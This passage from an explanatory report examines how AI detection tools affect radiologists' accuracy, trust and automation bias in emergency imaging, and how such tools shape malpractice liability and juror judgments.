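These radiologists had no time limit or emergency patients, and the algorithm was a research model published in 2019. The specialists' average opinion may sometimes be wrong, although the results held under several other definitions of the correct answer. Paying some radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation.

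### Who benefits from AI

Even when AI has no effect on average, it can help some radiologists a good deal and hurt others as much. In this experiment, 48% of radiologists improved with AI on the two main findings. Agarwal and colleagues cite a separate analysis of their data by Yu and others (2024), which covered 140 of the radiologists and 15 chest X-ray tasks. On a 100-point scale, the effect of AI on a radiologist's average error ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better, compared with average errors of 6 to 14 points without AI. On the question of whether an X-ray was abnormal, the effect varied more, from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better.

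Yu's team could not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and earlier use of AI tools were poor predictors, even in combination, and so was accuracy without AI. Less accurate radiologists did not benefit more when the team measured accuracy on one set of patients and benefit on another. They seemed to benefit most when the team used the same patients for both, because a radiologist who does unusually badly on some X-rays by chance will probably do better on them the second time, with or without AI. Radiologists who were better without AI mostly remained better with it.

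This may not contradict the mammogram and aneurysm experiments, where experience offered some protection, because those experiments measured resistance to wrong advice, while Yu's team measured the overall benefit of AI. In the aneurysm experiment, the trainees were the most easily misled, but they also had the most to gain because they missed far more aneurysms without AI. The neuroradiologists ignored the false flags, but they had less to gain because they already found 94% of the aneurysms. Yu's team also split radiologists at six years of experience, a much narrower contrast than the one between trainees and neuroradiologists. Agarwal and colleagues cite another analysis in which radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy gained more from AI.

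Commercial tools don't necessarily do better than the research algorithm. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* reports on a 2026 experiment in Munich with 1,200 consecutive patients. Five radiologists with one to six years of experience read the X-rays without AI and then with each of four products. Three radiologists became 6 to 17 seconds faster per case, and four felt more confident. No product consistently made them more accurate. In several pairings of radiologist and product, extra false positives made readings less accurate for fluid around the lungs and small spots in them.

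The patients were consecutive and the errors were ones the AI products actually made, so this study is a better guide to ordinary work than experiments that deliberately include many errors. However, the correct answers came from the final clinical reports, with CT results where available. If the software detected something real that the report had missed, and the patient had no CT, a radiologist who agreed with the software would have been marked wrong.

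### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Much of the conflict arises because the experiments counted different cases. The experiments with planted errors measured what happened when the advice was wrong, while Agarwal and colleagues measured the average over all their X-rays. The same radiologist can show both patterns, because someone who gives AI a low weight loses much of the benefit of its good advice and is still misled by some of its bad advice.

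The experiments also differed in what appeared on the screen and how often it was wrong.

| Experiment | What the reader saw | Cases with wrong AI output |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | A category | 12 of 40, after 10 correct ones |
| Taib and colleagues | Marks with scores | 28 of 60 |
| Bernstein and colleagues | "Normal" or "abnormal", with boxes in one round | 12 of 90 |
| Kim and colleagues | Marked spots | 10 of 20 |
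| Agarwal and colleagues | A probability for each finding | The algorithm's ordinary errors |

Readers have little room to compromise when the AI gives a category rather than a probability. Someone who raises their estimate from 20% to 38% after seeing the AI's probability has responded to the AI but would probably still report the finding as absent. A reader who sees the wrong BI-RADS category has to accept or reject it, unless there is another category between it and their own. This may explain part of the difference between the mammogram and chest X-ray results.

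Probabilities can also mislead readers. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes trainees who saw wrong estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the correct BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. None of these experiments showed readers the same errors both as categories and as probabilities, so the effect of the format is still uncertain.

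Whether radiologists saw the AI's advice before or after giving their own answer made little difference in the Milan experiment with altered mammogram advice. AuntMinnieEurope reports that radiologists who answered first changed a correct answer to match wrong advice in 33.9% of cases, compared with 36.1% when the advice came first. The harm was smaller in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, where people reading X-rays also answered first. Wrong AI feedback lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4. Neither experiment put readers under the time pressure that seems to make the order matter more.

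Belief in the tool is probably part of the explanation, but radiologists can believe in a tool and still give it little weight. After Agarwal and colleagues told participants how well the algorithm performed and showed them 50 examples, only 16% described it as inaccurate. Emergency radiologists may be more sceptical. In Del Gaizo's survey of teleradiologists who used a bleed detector, only two of 65 said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression.

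Readers also need to be able to check the advice. A neuroradiologist looking at a marked artery can often recognise a harmless loop, but a BI-RADS category is harder to check because it is a judgment about the whole mammogram. This could explain why even very experienced readers often made mistakes on the mammograms, while the neuroradiologists were no less certain about the arteries.

The planted errors were also far more common than errors would be in most hospitals. Such experiments can show how readers respond to a wrong result, but not how much harm AI does in a year. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) classes findings from simulated reading experiments as signals that need further testing. The same review describes a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Swedish breast screening. Readers with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading,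 and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Readers may still have made errors of omission, but the extra cancers the AI helped them find more than made up for these.

### Which error emergency AI is likelier to cause

Radiologists using emergency AI have many more chances to accept a false flag (an error of commission) than to overlook a bleed the AI missed (an error of omission), because most scans show no bleed. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model* reports that the AI in one trauma department falsely flagged 39 of 432 head CTs and missed one bleed. In Moscow, false flags outnumbered missed bleeds by more than six to one.

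Radiologists reject most of these false flags. The Moscow radiologists followed at most 1.4% of theirs, far below the rates in the mammogram experiments, and they caught every bleed the AI missed. However, Khoruzhaya and colleagues note that using the AI was optional. Some radiologists may not have opened its results, in which case they couldn't have been misled by them.

Radiologists who dismiss flags too readily can also miss real bleeds. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* found that many false flags on emergency head CTs were easy for a person to dismiss. But the AI tools also flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed, eight of which a second radiologist also missed.

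The before-and-after study by Savage's team gives the best indication of which error is more common in practice. After radiologists began using the software, false reports of a bleed became more common, while the share of bleeds they found hardly changed. With AI, they missed about 15 of 1,368 bleeds. If the software missed 6% of those bleeds, as the German software did, it missed about 82. The radiologists must then have found at least 67 of those 82, or more than 80%. In the eye-tracking experiment, readers found only 39% of the cancers that the AI had missed.

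Emergency AI probably causes more errors of commission than of omission, but each error of omission may do more harm, especially if the patient is then given a clot-dissolving drug.

Errors of omission are also harder to count. Weissflog and colleagues note that the US veterans' teleradiology program used the radiologist's report as the correct answer. If the software and the radiologist both missed a bleed, the program therefore counted the AI's result as correct. Scans with a bleed that the software had missed took about a minute longer to read, but this figure includes only the bleeds that radiologists found, so it may not reflect how carefully they read AI-negative scans in general.

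## How trust develops in daily emergency use

Experiments that give radiologists wrong AI advice last a few hours or weeks, but radiologists in a hospital may work with the same AI tool for years. In that time they can learn how often it is wrong, or just get used to it. The longest record of how they use such a tool comes from the US health system that introduced an AI platform for detecting pulmonary embolism (PE) at eight sites between 2019 and 2022.

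### Agreement with flags for lung clots

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues compared the platform's output with the signed radiology report for 53,880 scans.

| | Radiologist reported a clot | Radiologist reported no clot |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged the scan | 8.9% of scans | 1.7% |
| AI result was negative | 1.6% | 87.8% |

Radiologists agreed with 84% of flags and 97% of AI-negative results. (These averages count each radiologist equally. Counting each scan equally gives 84% and 98%.)

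The paper concludes that radiologists accept AI-negative results more readily than flags, but the two kinds of disagreement were almost equally common. Radiologists rejected about 940 flags and reported clots on about 850 AI-negative scans. These make up 16% of flags but only 2% of AI-negative scans, because the software flagged far fewer scans than it cleared. The same gap appears when the software's results are compared against the radiologists' reports. The software flagged 85% of the scans on which radiologists reported a clot and cleared 98% of the rest. That difference doesn't reflect any willingness by the software to agree, so the gap in radiologists' agreement rates doesn't by itself show that they accept negative results more readily.

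The same caution applies to a study at Northwell Health in New York. Iversen (2026), in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*, reports that the software and radiologists agreed on 98.2% of negative scans and 93.8% of positive ones, and suggests that the software may be especially useful for ruling out a clot. But most scans show no clot, so two readers will nearly always agree more often on the negative ones.

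The radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study also had a better tool than the published averages would suggest. It flagged 10.7% of scans in total, whereas a tool with the pooled specificity for PE software (86%) would have falsely flagged more than 12% of them.

Radiologists can also agree with a flag without relying on it. Triage software is supposed to alert them before they open a scan, but the typical radiologist here had already opened 99.7% of cases when the alert arrived. Many had probably seen the clot, or were about to, and would have reported it anyway.

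Radiologists rejected slightly fewer AI flags at night (15.4%) than by day (18.5%). Hurry or tiredness may have increased their reliance on the AI, but the difference could also be due to chance. Rejection rates were also similar for emergency scans (15.9%) and other scans (17.2%).

### Why radiologists rejected fewer flags

In the first year, radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's flags. The rate fell to about 12% by the second year and then stayed roughly level. Emergency department scans showed the same pattern. Throughout, radiologists reported a clot on only 2% to 3% of AI-negative scans.

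This could mean that they learned to recognise correct flags, that they started deferring to the software, or that the flags got better. Here is how each explanation could produce the same fall, per 100 flags:

| Explanation | Correct flags, year one | Correct flags, year two | Radiologists' mistakes, year one | Radiologists' mistakes, year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 88 | 88 | 18 real clots rejected | None |
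| Deference | 70 | 70 | None | 18 false clots accepted |
| Better flags | 70 | 88 | None | None |

The rejection rate falls from 30% to 12% in every row. In the first row, patients benefit from the change, while in the second, 18 patients take a blood thinner they don't need. To determine which row applied, the researchers would have needed someone to establish which flags were right, independently of the radiologist's report. Their paper doesn't settle whether the fall reflects learning or automation bias, and adds that hospitals may encourage radiologists to agree with the software to avoid missed diagnoses.

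If radiologists had accepted 18 more of every 100 flags through learning or deference, they would have diagnosed about two more clots per 100 scans. But the monthly diagnosis rate did not visibly change, averaging 10.1% before the platform and 10.3% with it. Fewer false flags would explain why radiologists accepted a larger share of flags without diagnosing more clots. However, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say the platform's core functionality stayed the same while its interface improved, with changes such as closer links to the queue and the image viewer. A change in patients could also have hidden a rise in diagnoses. The emergency department's share of scans grew from 56% to 75%, and the pandemic began half a year after the first sites went live.

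The radiologists also changed. On average, each read these scans in only about 20 months of the AI period, so many of those accepting flags in year five had probably not been there to reject them in year one. The yearly figures are also simple averages across sites, so a site with 2,625 scans counts as much as one with 47,175. Only the three busiest sites had the platform for most of the first year. If the smaller sites rejected fewer flags from the start, the average would have fallen as they joined, even if no one changed their behaviour.

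Learning also takes practice, and most of these radiologists got little. The busiest quarter read a median of 982 scans each with AI and saw roughly 100 flags each. The 44 radiologists in the least busy quarter read 300 scans between them and saw about 32 flags in total, fewer than one each.

### How much radiologists differ

Some radiologists seem far more willing to reject flags than others. In the fifth year, those at the 95th percentile rejected about half, while the median radiologist rejected none. The researchers see this as evidence of large and lasting differences in how people work with AI.

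Part of the variation in radiologists' rejection rates is surely due to chance. A radiologist who gets two AI flags in a year and rejects one has a rejection rate of 50%. Someone who gets three flags and has a 13% chance of rejecting each has about a two in three chance of rejecting none. With so few flags per person, radiologists who were all equally likely to reject a flag would still have different rejection rates.

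Female radiologists rejected 11.6% of the AI's flags, and male radiologists rejected 18.0%. The difference was barely statistically significant and was one of many comparisons. Experience made no clear difference. Radiologists within five years of medical school agreed with 83% of flags, and those with more than 20 years agreed with 81%.

The platform also logged how often each radiologist moved the pointer over an alert's preview image, which the researchers call engagement.

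| Share of alerts the radiologist hovered over (group average) | Agreement with flags |
|---|---|
| 8% | 81% |
| 18% | 88% |
| 26% | 91% |
| 45% | 81% |

Radiologists who looked at a moderate share of the previews agreed with the AI most often. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who looked at the fewest ignored the alerts and relied on their own reading, while those who looked at the most examined the AI's evidence and found reasons to reject it. The researchers speculate that the moderate level may be a "sweet spot".

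The sweet spot is only where agreement with the AI was highest. If 81% of the flags were right, radiologists who agreed with 91% of them accepted at least ten false clots per 100 flags. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since radiologists who get more doubtful flags have more reason to look at the previews. A low score doesn't show that a radiologist ignored the finding either, because someone who already has the full scan open may not need a preview.

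### Follow-up scans and other outcomes

A later scan may not show whether the radiologist or the software was right. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. When the radiologist had reported a clot on the first scan that the software hadn't flagged, neither found a clot on 54% of the repeat scans.

The percentages correspond to just 26 of 48 patients, and clots can shrink or disappear under treatment, so the figures are not a reliable measure of how often radiologists are wrong to overrule the AI. Even when the radiologist and the software had both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one again on only 36% of repeat scans.

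Patients who come back for a second scan are also a selected group, because doctors usually repeat a scan when a patient has got worse or when they doubt the first result. Of the patients whose clot only the radiologist had seen, 9.4% returned, compared with 3.5% of those whom both the radiologist and the AI had cleared. These figures exclude patients who recovered at home or died before anyone could repeat the scan.

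The figures for rejected flags are even smaller. About 26 of those patients returned, and in eight of them both the radiologist and the software now saw a clot. The radiologist may have wrongly dismissed a clot in some of the eight, and in others the clot may have formed later.

The death rates don't show whether the software helped or harmed patients either. The paper describes mortality as roughly unchanged, and over one year it was (11.7% before and 11.8% after), but deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1%, which is more than chance would easily explain. The pandemic and the growing share of emergency patients are more likely causes than the software, but changes that large make the before-and-after comparison inconclusive.

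The paper also reports that diagnosis time, which it sometimes calls reading time, stayed at about 3.6 hours per scan. This was measured from when a doctor ordered the scan, so it includes waiting for the scanner, the scan itself and the queue. For patients with a clot, the average rose by 23 minutes, which the researchers take as a sign that radiologists spent longer reviewing flagged findings. But the typical radiologist took only about 15 minutes from draft to signed report, so most of the extra time probably came from elsewhere in the process.

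Monthly scans per radiologist nearly doubled in the AI period, from 5.3 to 10.4. This is weak evidence of faster work, because the number of radiologists reading these scans fell from 309 to 187. The scans were also a small part of a radiologist's job, averaging about one every three days even in the AI period.

### What teleradiologists say about a bleed detector

The PE study recorded only what radiologists did. Del Gaizo's survey collected only opinions, asking 65 radiologists in the US veterans' teleradiology program about their bleed detector. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* had already measured how the same version performed there, so the radiologists' answers can be compared with the detector's measured performance.

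| Statement | Radiologists who agreed | Measured in the same program |
|---|---|---|
| The AI identifies most bleeds | 32.3% | It flagged 75.6% of the bleeds radiologists reported |
| It rarely misses clinically important bleeds | 43.1% | It missed 24.4% of reported bleeds, of unknown importance |
| False flags are rare enough to be acceptable | 18.5% | 79% of flags were false |
| It has reduced my reading time | 10.8% | Average reading time did not fall |
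| I read AI-negative scans less thoroughly | 6.2% | Average reading time for these scans did not fall |

The radiologists' answers about false flags and time fit the measurements well, but their first answer doesn't. Only a third agreed that the tool flagged most bleeds, although it flagged three in four. Their annoyance at the false flags may have made them judge the rest of the tool's performance more harshly.

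About half of them (50.8%) said they trusted the AI when it agreed with their own interpretation, but only 3.1% trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. That was mostly sensible at this program because bleeds were rare. If the radiologist in the earlier example, who misses 5% of bleeds, sees none on a scan that this software has flagged, the chance of a bleed is about one in 75. This assumes that the radiologist's errors and the software's errors are independent.

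One in 75 is still reason to look again before giving a clot-dissolving drug. If radiologists trust the AI only when it agrees with them, it can make them more confident but can't help them correct their mistakes.

Flags seem to affect even radiologists who say they don't trust them. In the survey, 31% agreed that frequent false flags made them second-guess their decisions, and some said they had consulted colleagues unnecessarily. In the mammogram experiments, wrong advice misled even very experienced readers. Presumably, few of them would have admitted beforehand that this could happen.

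Four radiologists (6.2%), none of them a neuroradiologist, admitted to reading AI-negative scans less thoroughly. Reading times are too blunt a measure to confirm that the habit is rare. If four radiologists in 65 had cut two minutes from each of these scans and the rest had changed nothing, the average would have fallen by about seven seconds, far less than reading times vary with the difficulty of the scan. The eye-tracking experiment with mammograms also showed that time isn't the same as attention. The 6.2% figure is probably too low, because respondents may be reluctant to admit to careless reading, even anonymously, according to Del Gaizo's paper.

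Emergency radiologists elsewhere also report mixed feelings. *Radiologists' perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in emergency radiology* (Centini, Fedorov and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2025) found that 13% felt very comfortable relying on AI for diagnosis, 39% somewhat comfortable and 33% uncomfortable. More than half (54%) thought that less experienced radiologists trusted AI more, but the PE study found no such pattern in what radiologists did.

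The survey is weak evidence about radiologists in general. Its organisers sent about 5,000 emails to people who had recently published in radiology journals and got 57 replies, 91% of them from academic hospitals. Only 17 respondents (30%) worked mainly in emergency radiology, and 39% of all respondents never used AI for emergency imaging.

### The cues radiologists use in place of a check

When radiologists have no time to check a result properly, they have to judge it by other signs. For *From resistance to reliance* (2026), Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues interviewed 18 radiologists at a Dutch cancer institute and a hospital in Zurich about what makes them trust AI. All of them had used AI, some for strokes or lung clots.

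All 18 named time as a factor and 17 named accuracy. The institution behind the tool mattered to 16, published evidence to 11, colleagues' opinions to ten and transparency to nine. (The counts show how many people raised a subject, not how much it affects their decisions.)

How long a tool takes affects whether radiologists use it, but is not evidence that its results are right. One interviewee would not use a program that took ten minutes per scan, even if it was accurate. Transparency mattered less to interviewees than the debate about explainable AI might suggest. Most didn't want full technical details, and many compared AI to a CT or MRI scanner, which they understand just well enough to notice when something has gone wrong.

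Radiologists can always compare the AI's result with their own reading, and agreement between the two makes a finding more likely to be real. In the veterans' program, a bleed reported by the radiologist in the example above would be real about 73% of the time. If the software had also flagged the scan, that would rise to about 96%, again assuming independent errors.

Disagreement is harder to interpret because studies differ on whether the radiologist or the AI is more often right. Respiratory Therapy reports on a study of Aidoc's PE software in which chest specialists settled every disagreement. The radiologist was right in 88.7% of them and the AI in 11.3%. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* suggests nearly the opposite. Across 3,316 scans for suspected PE, the software missed 23 clots and raised two false alarms, while radiologists missed 60 and raised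 nine. If the software and the radiologists never made the same error, they disagreed 94 times and the software was right in 69 of those cases, or 73%.

The difference may come from whether the radiologists saw the AI's result before writing their reports. In the Aidoc study they did, so they could accept the correct flags and disagree only when they had a reason to. In the other study, researchers ran the software on old scans and compared its output with the original reports. A first impression that conflicts with the AI is therefore probably less reliable than the same opinion after a second look.

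*External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* shows that a second look can reduce errors. At three centres, radiologists alone made 29 errors and the software alone made 43, but together they made seven. If the radiologists had kept their own view in every disagreement, they would still have made all 29 errors.

A tool's published accuracy is a better cue for trust if radiologists adjust it for how common the condition is among their own patients. Weissflog and colleagues list a positive predictive value of 79.2% for the bleed detector in Savage's study and 21.1% for the one in the veterans' program. Most of that gap seems to come from bleeds being more common in Savage's study, where the accuracy figures imply that about 20% of scans showed one. If that detector had kept the same sensitivity and specificity on the veterans' scans, its flags would have been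 right only about 30% of the time.

The radiologists in *Implementing a Commercial AI Fracture Detection Tool in Health Care* asked for local validation before they would trust the software, which seems like the right request. Half of Chupetlovska's interviewees wanted to know which patients' data a tool had been trained on.

Three interviewees would tolerate some false flags if the AI could catch things they might miss, and pulmonary embolism (PE) was a common example. The chance of catching a missed finding is a good reason to look at a flagged scan, but the danger of a condition doesn't make the flag more likely to be correct.

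The size and location of a clot are better guides to whether the software is likely to be right. In *Evaluation of artificial intelligence for pulmonary embolism detection on CTPA*, a study of 50 patients, the software was most accurate in large arteries. It missed more clots and raised more false alarms in small branches. Unfortunately, radiologists in a hurry need the least help with large clots in main arteries, where the software is most accurate.

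For some findings, AI and radiologists disagree so often that a disagreement gives the radiologist almost no information. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compared AI results with radiologists' reports on 650 chest CTs and found at least one difference in 546. The specialist who reviewed those 546 agreed with the radiologist's report in all but two.

Ten interviewees said colleagues' opinions influenced them, especially when people they respected reported good experiences. Colleagues at the same hospital see the same kinds of patients and use the same scanners, so their experience is more relevant than a study done elsewhere, but it usually covers only a handful of cases. Before a public hospital in Brisbane introduced AI for chest CTs, four of its radiologists tried the software and liked it, but the full rollout went badly.

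Most interviewees preferred AI tools from universities or other non-commercial developers, and trusted them more if reputable hospitals had adopted them. Reputation may help screen out the worst products, but it is a poor guide to accuracy at a particular hospital, as Antulov and colleagues found with an FDA-cleared bleed detector whose flags were mostly false. Two interviewees said a good reputation might persuade them to try a tool, but its accuracy would decide whether they kept using it.

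A developer's reputation, a colleague's opinion and the tool's overall record can help a radiologist decide how much to trust the software in general, but they are the same for every scan. To judge whether the flag on a particular patient's scan is wrong, the radiologist has only the type of finding, the patient information on the request form, and what they can see in a quick look at the images.

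### How false flags and a bad start lower trust

The Brisbane rollout shows how trust can fall. For *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) interviewed radiologists, trainees and the staff who run the scanners. They did 16 interviews in the year before the software arrived, nine during the eight-week rollout and 18 in the year after.

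Before they used the software, radiologists were cautiously willing to try it. One trainee thought it would be "almost negligent not to look at it." In use, it marked too much. A trainee called it "a splatter approach", and a consultant complained that it had circled faeces in the bowel on a chest CT. It also produced extra series of images to scroll through, and its results sometimes came late, so one consultant held reports back for hours in case more findings appeared.

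A year later, some of the technical faults had gone, but much of the mistrust remained. One consultant compared the AI to "the registrar with clever ideas, but they're all wrong." Others read the scan themselves, often wrote the report, and only then looked at the AI's marks in case they had missed something. Naicker and colleagues conclude that the early problems left a lasting impression. Only nine people took part in more than one interview, though, so some of the change may reflect who was working there at the time.

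Bad luck alone can give a radiologist a poor first impression of an AI tool. Suppose 56% of a tool's flags are correct, as in the example of a bleed detector at 5% prevalence. In a department of 40 radiologists, three or four will see three false flags in a row when they start using it, and about seven will see three correct ones. The two groups could easily draw opposite conclusions about the same software and pass them on to colleagues.

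Mistrust can then last because a radiologist who stops opening the AI's results won't notice when an update improves them. In the veterans' program, 13 comments were negative about the tool as a whole, including "Please remove AI completely," and only 29% of respondents recommended keeping it.

By contrast, radiologists using the PE platform rejected fewer flags as the years went by. They rejected 16% of flags over the whole period, while radiologists in the veterans' program reported no bleed on 79% of flagged scans. The trends most likely differed because a larger share of the PE platform's flags were right. If so, radiologists at both places adjusted to what they saw, and the low trust in the bleed detector was reasonable.

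Radiologists have much less chance to adjust their trust in AI-negative results. In the veterans' program, the software raised 4,464 false flags and missed 384 bleeds that a radiologist then reported. In the survey, 22 comments were complaints about false flags and only four were about missed bleeds. Each false flag appears on the screen and takes time to dismiss, but a radiologist notices a miss only after finding the bleed without help. If the radiologist misses it too, the software's error stays hidden, at least until the patient comes back.

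## Who answers for a hurried decision made with AI

A missed bleed may be discovered only when the patient returns sicker, and the patient or family may then sue. In the United States and Germany, they generally have to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and harmed the patient as a result. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes how courts in the two countries decide whether care fell short. An American jury of laypeople typically weighs testimony from experts hired by each side, while a German court usually appoints its own medical expert, whose opinion is often decisive.

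Traditional doctrine holds the clinician liable, according to *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, but AI makes fault harder to assign because the hospital chose the software, the manufacturer tested it, and an opaque system's errors are hard to explain. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of radiologists expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, while another 41% wanted the radiologist and the manufacturer to share it.

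### The AI result as evidence

*Radiologist burnout* notes that some hospitals permanently store the AI's findings with the images. A lawyer can then compare the AI's flag with the signed report. If the radiologist rejected a flag and the patient had a bleed, the radiologist appears to have ignored a warning. If the radiologist accepted a false flag for a bleed and a stroke patient went without a clot-dissolving drug, the images suggest that nobody checked the flag.

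Missing a finding is probably the greater legal risk. By one count, missed findings underlie 78% of malpractice suits against radiologists.

Courts also see an unrepresentative sample of the flags that radiologists reject. In the earlier example of a bleed detector at 5% prevalence, the radiologist rejects about 380 flags in every 10,000 scans and is right about 357 of them. Only the other 23 patients, whose bleeds the software correctly flagged, could sue over a missed bleed. Unless the defence brings up the 357, the jury hears only about a flag that the radiologist was wrong to reject.

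### The lawsuit over reading speed

Lawyers can also ask how long the radiologist looked. In a 2020 Florida case, a radiologist allegedly missed a subdural bleed in a 64-year-old man. Subpoenaed keystroke data showed that the radiologist had spent 6 minutes 27 seconds on a CT of the head and neck. The patient's lawyer argued that this averaged half a second per image and was therefore careless. The argument helped secure a larger settlement, reported at $2 million. Because the case settled, no court ruled on whether half a second is too short.

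A group of vision scientists and radiologists estimated that a busy American radiologist has about 0.86 seconds per CT image, but they object to using the average time per image to judge how careful a reading was. In this case, the radiologist spent about half a second on each of about 774 images. Slices five times as thick would have produced a fifth as many images, so the same reading would have averaged about two and a half seconds per image without being any more careful.

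The American College of Radiology doesn't set a minimum viewing time, and the times found in experiments with chest X-rays vary too widely to base one on. Readers almost always notice obvious cancers in a quarter of a second, but they miss some subtle ones however long they look.

The group also argues that reading at under a second per image can't be negligent, because it is the current standard of care. This argument is weaker, since half a second is well below even the group's own estimate and a whole profession can work too fast. Tacconelli and colleagues explain that courts in both countries have moved away from judging doctors mainly by customary practice. Courts now ask what a competent doctor would have done in the circumstances, with the knowledge and resources available. A radiologist could still point to a long queue and the lack of a colleague to share it.

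The patient's lawyer could have made a better comparison using whole scans. Radiologists in the US veterans' teleradiology program averaged 8 minutes 25 seconds on an unremarkable head CT alone, so 6 minutes 27 seconds for the head and neck was quick. A study of almost 3 million teleradiology cases also gives some evidence that pace matters, since radiologists averaged 13 examinations an hour on shifts with an error and 11 on shifts without one. But an average can't show that another minute would have revealed this man's bleed, and radiologists often look straight at an abnormality and fail to report it.

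AI software gives lawyers more data to request. The pulmonary embolism platform, for example, logged whether each radiologist moved the pointer over an alert's preview image. A lawyer could use that log to argue that a radiologist rejected an alert without looking at the evidence, even if the radiologist had the full scan open at the time.

### How jurors respond when the AI found the bleed

Michael Bernstein, who led the chest X-ray experiment with invented AI results, has also studied how AI affects jurors. In a study published in 2025, his team at Brown University asked members of the public to judge a fictional radiologist accused of missing a finding. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 people read about a brain bleed and 682 about lung cancer. Each read one of five versions of the case, then said whether the radiologist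 had met the duty of care.

| Version of the case | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned that 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and jurors learned that 50% of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

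The share siding with the patient was about 17 percentage points higher when the AI had found the bleed than when there was no AI. The share was slightly lower when the AI had also missed the bleed, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Learning the AI's error rates made jurors more lenient in the brain bleed case. Bernstein suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right, and sympathise more with the radiologist once they know the AI makes mistakes. The effect was much smaller in the cancer case, and with about 136 people in each group, drops of six or seven points are weak evidence that the error rates helped the radiologist at all.

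The 50% figure is realistic for emergency work. In the example at 5% prevalence, 44% of flags are false, and in the Danish study 79% were false. But a high rate of false flags may be more useful as a defence in court than as a reason to reject a particular flag, because a flagged patient in the example still has a 6% chance of a bleed after the radiologist has found none.

The 1% figure could mislead a jury, because where bleeds are rare, even useless software is seldom wrong when it reports no bleed. The jurors may have taken the low figure to mean the bleed was unusually hard to see.

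Doctors may judge a colleague who rejects AI advice much as laypeople do. Tacconelli and colleagues asked 248 German physicians and 1,202 US adults to rate a fictional doctor's decision about chemotherapy on a seven-point scale. When the AI recommended the standard dose, physicians gave the doctor an average of 6.03 for accepting the advice and 5.31 for rejecting it. The difference was almost the same among the US adults, who gave 5.45 and 4.74. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, both groups rated accepting and rejecting it similarly. The comparison with radiology is loose because an AI flag on a scan reports a finding rather than recommending a treatment. Still, the study suggests that a court-appointed expert wouldn't necessarily be more forgiving than a jury of a doctor who rejected AI advice.

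Fear of blame gives radiologists a reason to accept flags they don't believe. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," Bernstein's colleague Grayson Baird says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Baird adds that patients then face anxiety and further tests. In the example, if radiologists reported a possible bleed on every disputed scan, about 15 patients would have more tests or a drug withheld for each one who benefited. Those 15 could sue too, but Bernstein's experiments covered only missed findings, so they can't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who accepted a false flag.

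### Reading once or twice

In an experiment with 282 people, jurors were more lenient when the radiologist had read the scan before seeing the AI's result. Bernstein's team describes the experiment in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. The jurors read about a 50-year-old who came to the emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms and had a head CT. The AI correctly flagged a bleed, but the radiologist saw none. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

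In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result already visible. In the other, the radiologist read it first without AI and then again with it. After the single reading, 106 of 142 people (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after the double reading. (Penn State describes this as "almost 50% more likely", but the counts give 41%.) The 53% is close to the 56% who sided with the patient in the first study's version without AI, so reading twice may remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with the software.

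The reason jurors favored two readings is unclear. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI, but the radiologist in this case had overruled it. Jurors may have thought that two looks showed more care than one, or they may have valued an opinion formed without the AI. A third version, in which the radiologist looked twice with the AI's result visible both times, could have distinguished between these explanations.

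The patient suffered the same harm in both versions, and the radiologist who read the scan twice made the same mistake both times. The experiment therefore shows how a radiologist can look more careful to a jury, but that may not reduce missed bleeds. Participants also judged a short written case, whereas a real jury would hear experts and discuss the evidence. Most malpractice cases settle before trial, although lawyers presumably negotiate with a jury's likely verdict in mind.

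### The time a second reading takes

Bernstein acknowledges in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that reading a scan twice takes longer, and says each practice has to weigh the extra time against the lower legal risk. How much longer it takes depends on which scans get a second reading and how thorough that reading is.

Reading every head CT twice in full would halve the number a radiologist can get through in seven hours, from about 50 to 25. Repeating only the flagged scans costs much less, at least if the software is fairly specific:

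| Second reading of flagged scans | German software, about 4 flags | Danish software, about 15 flags |
|---|---|---|
| Full reading, 8.5 minutes | 34 minutes | 2 hours 8 minutes |
| Quick look, 74 seconds | 5 minutes | 19 minutes |

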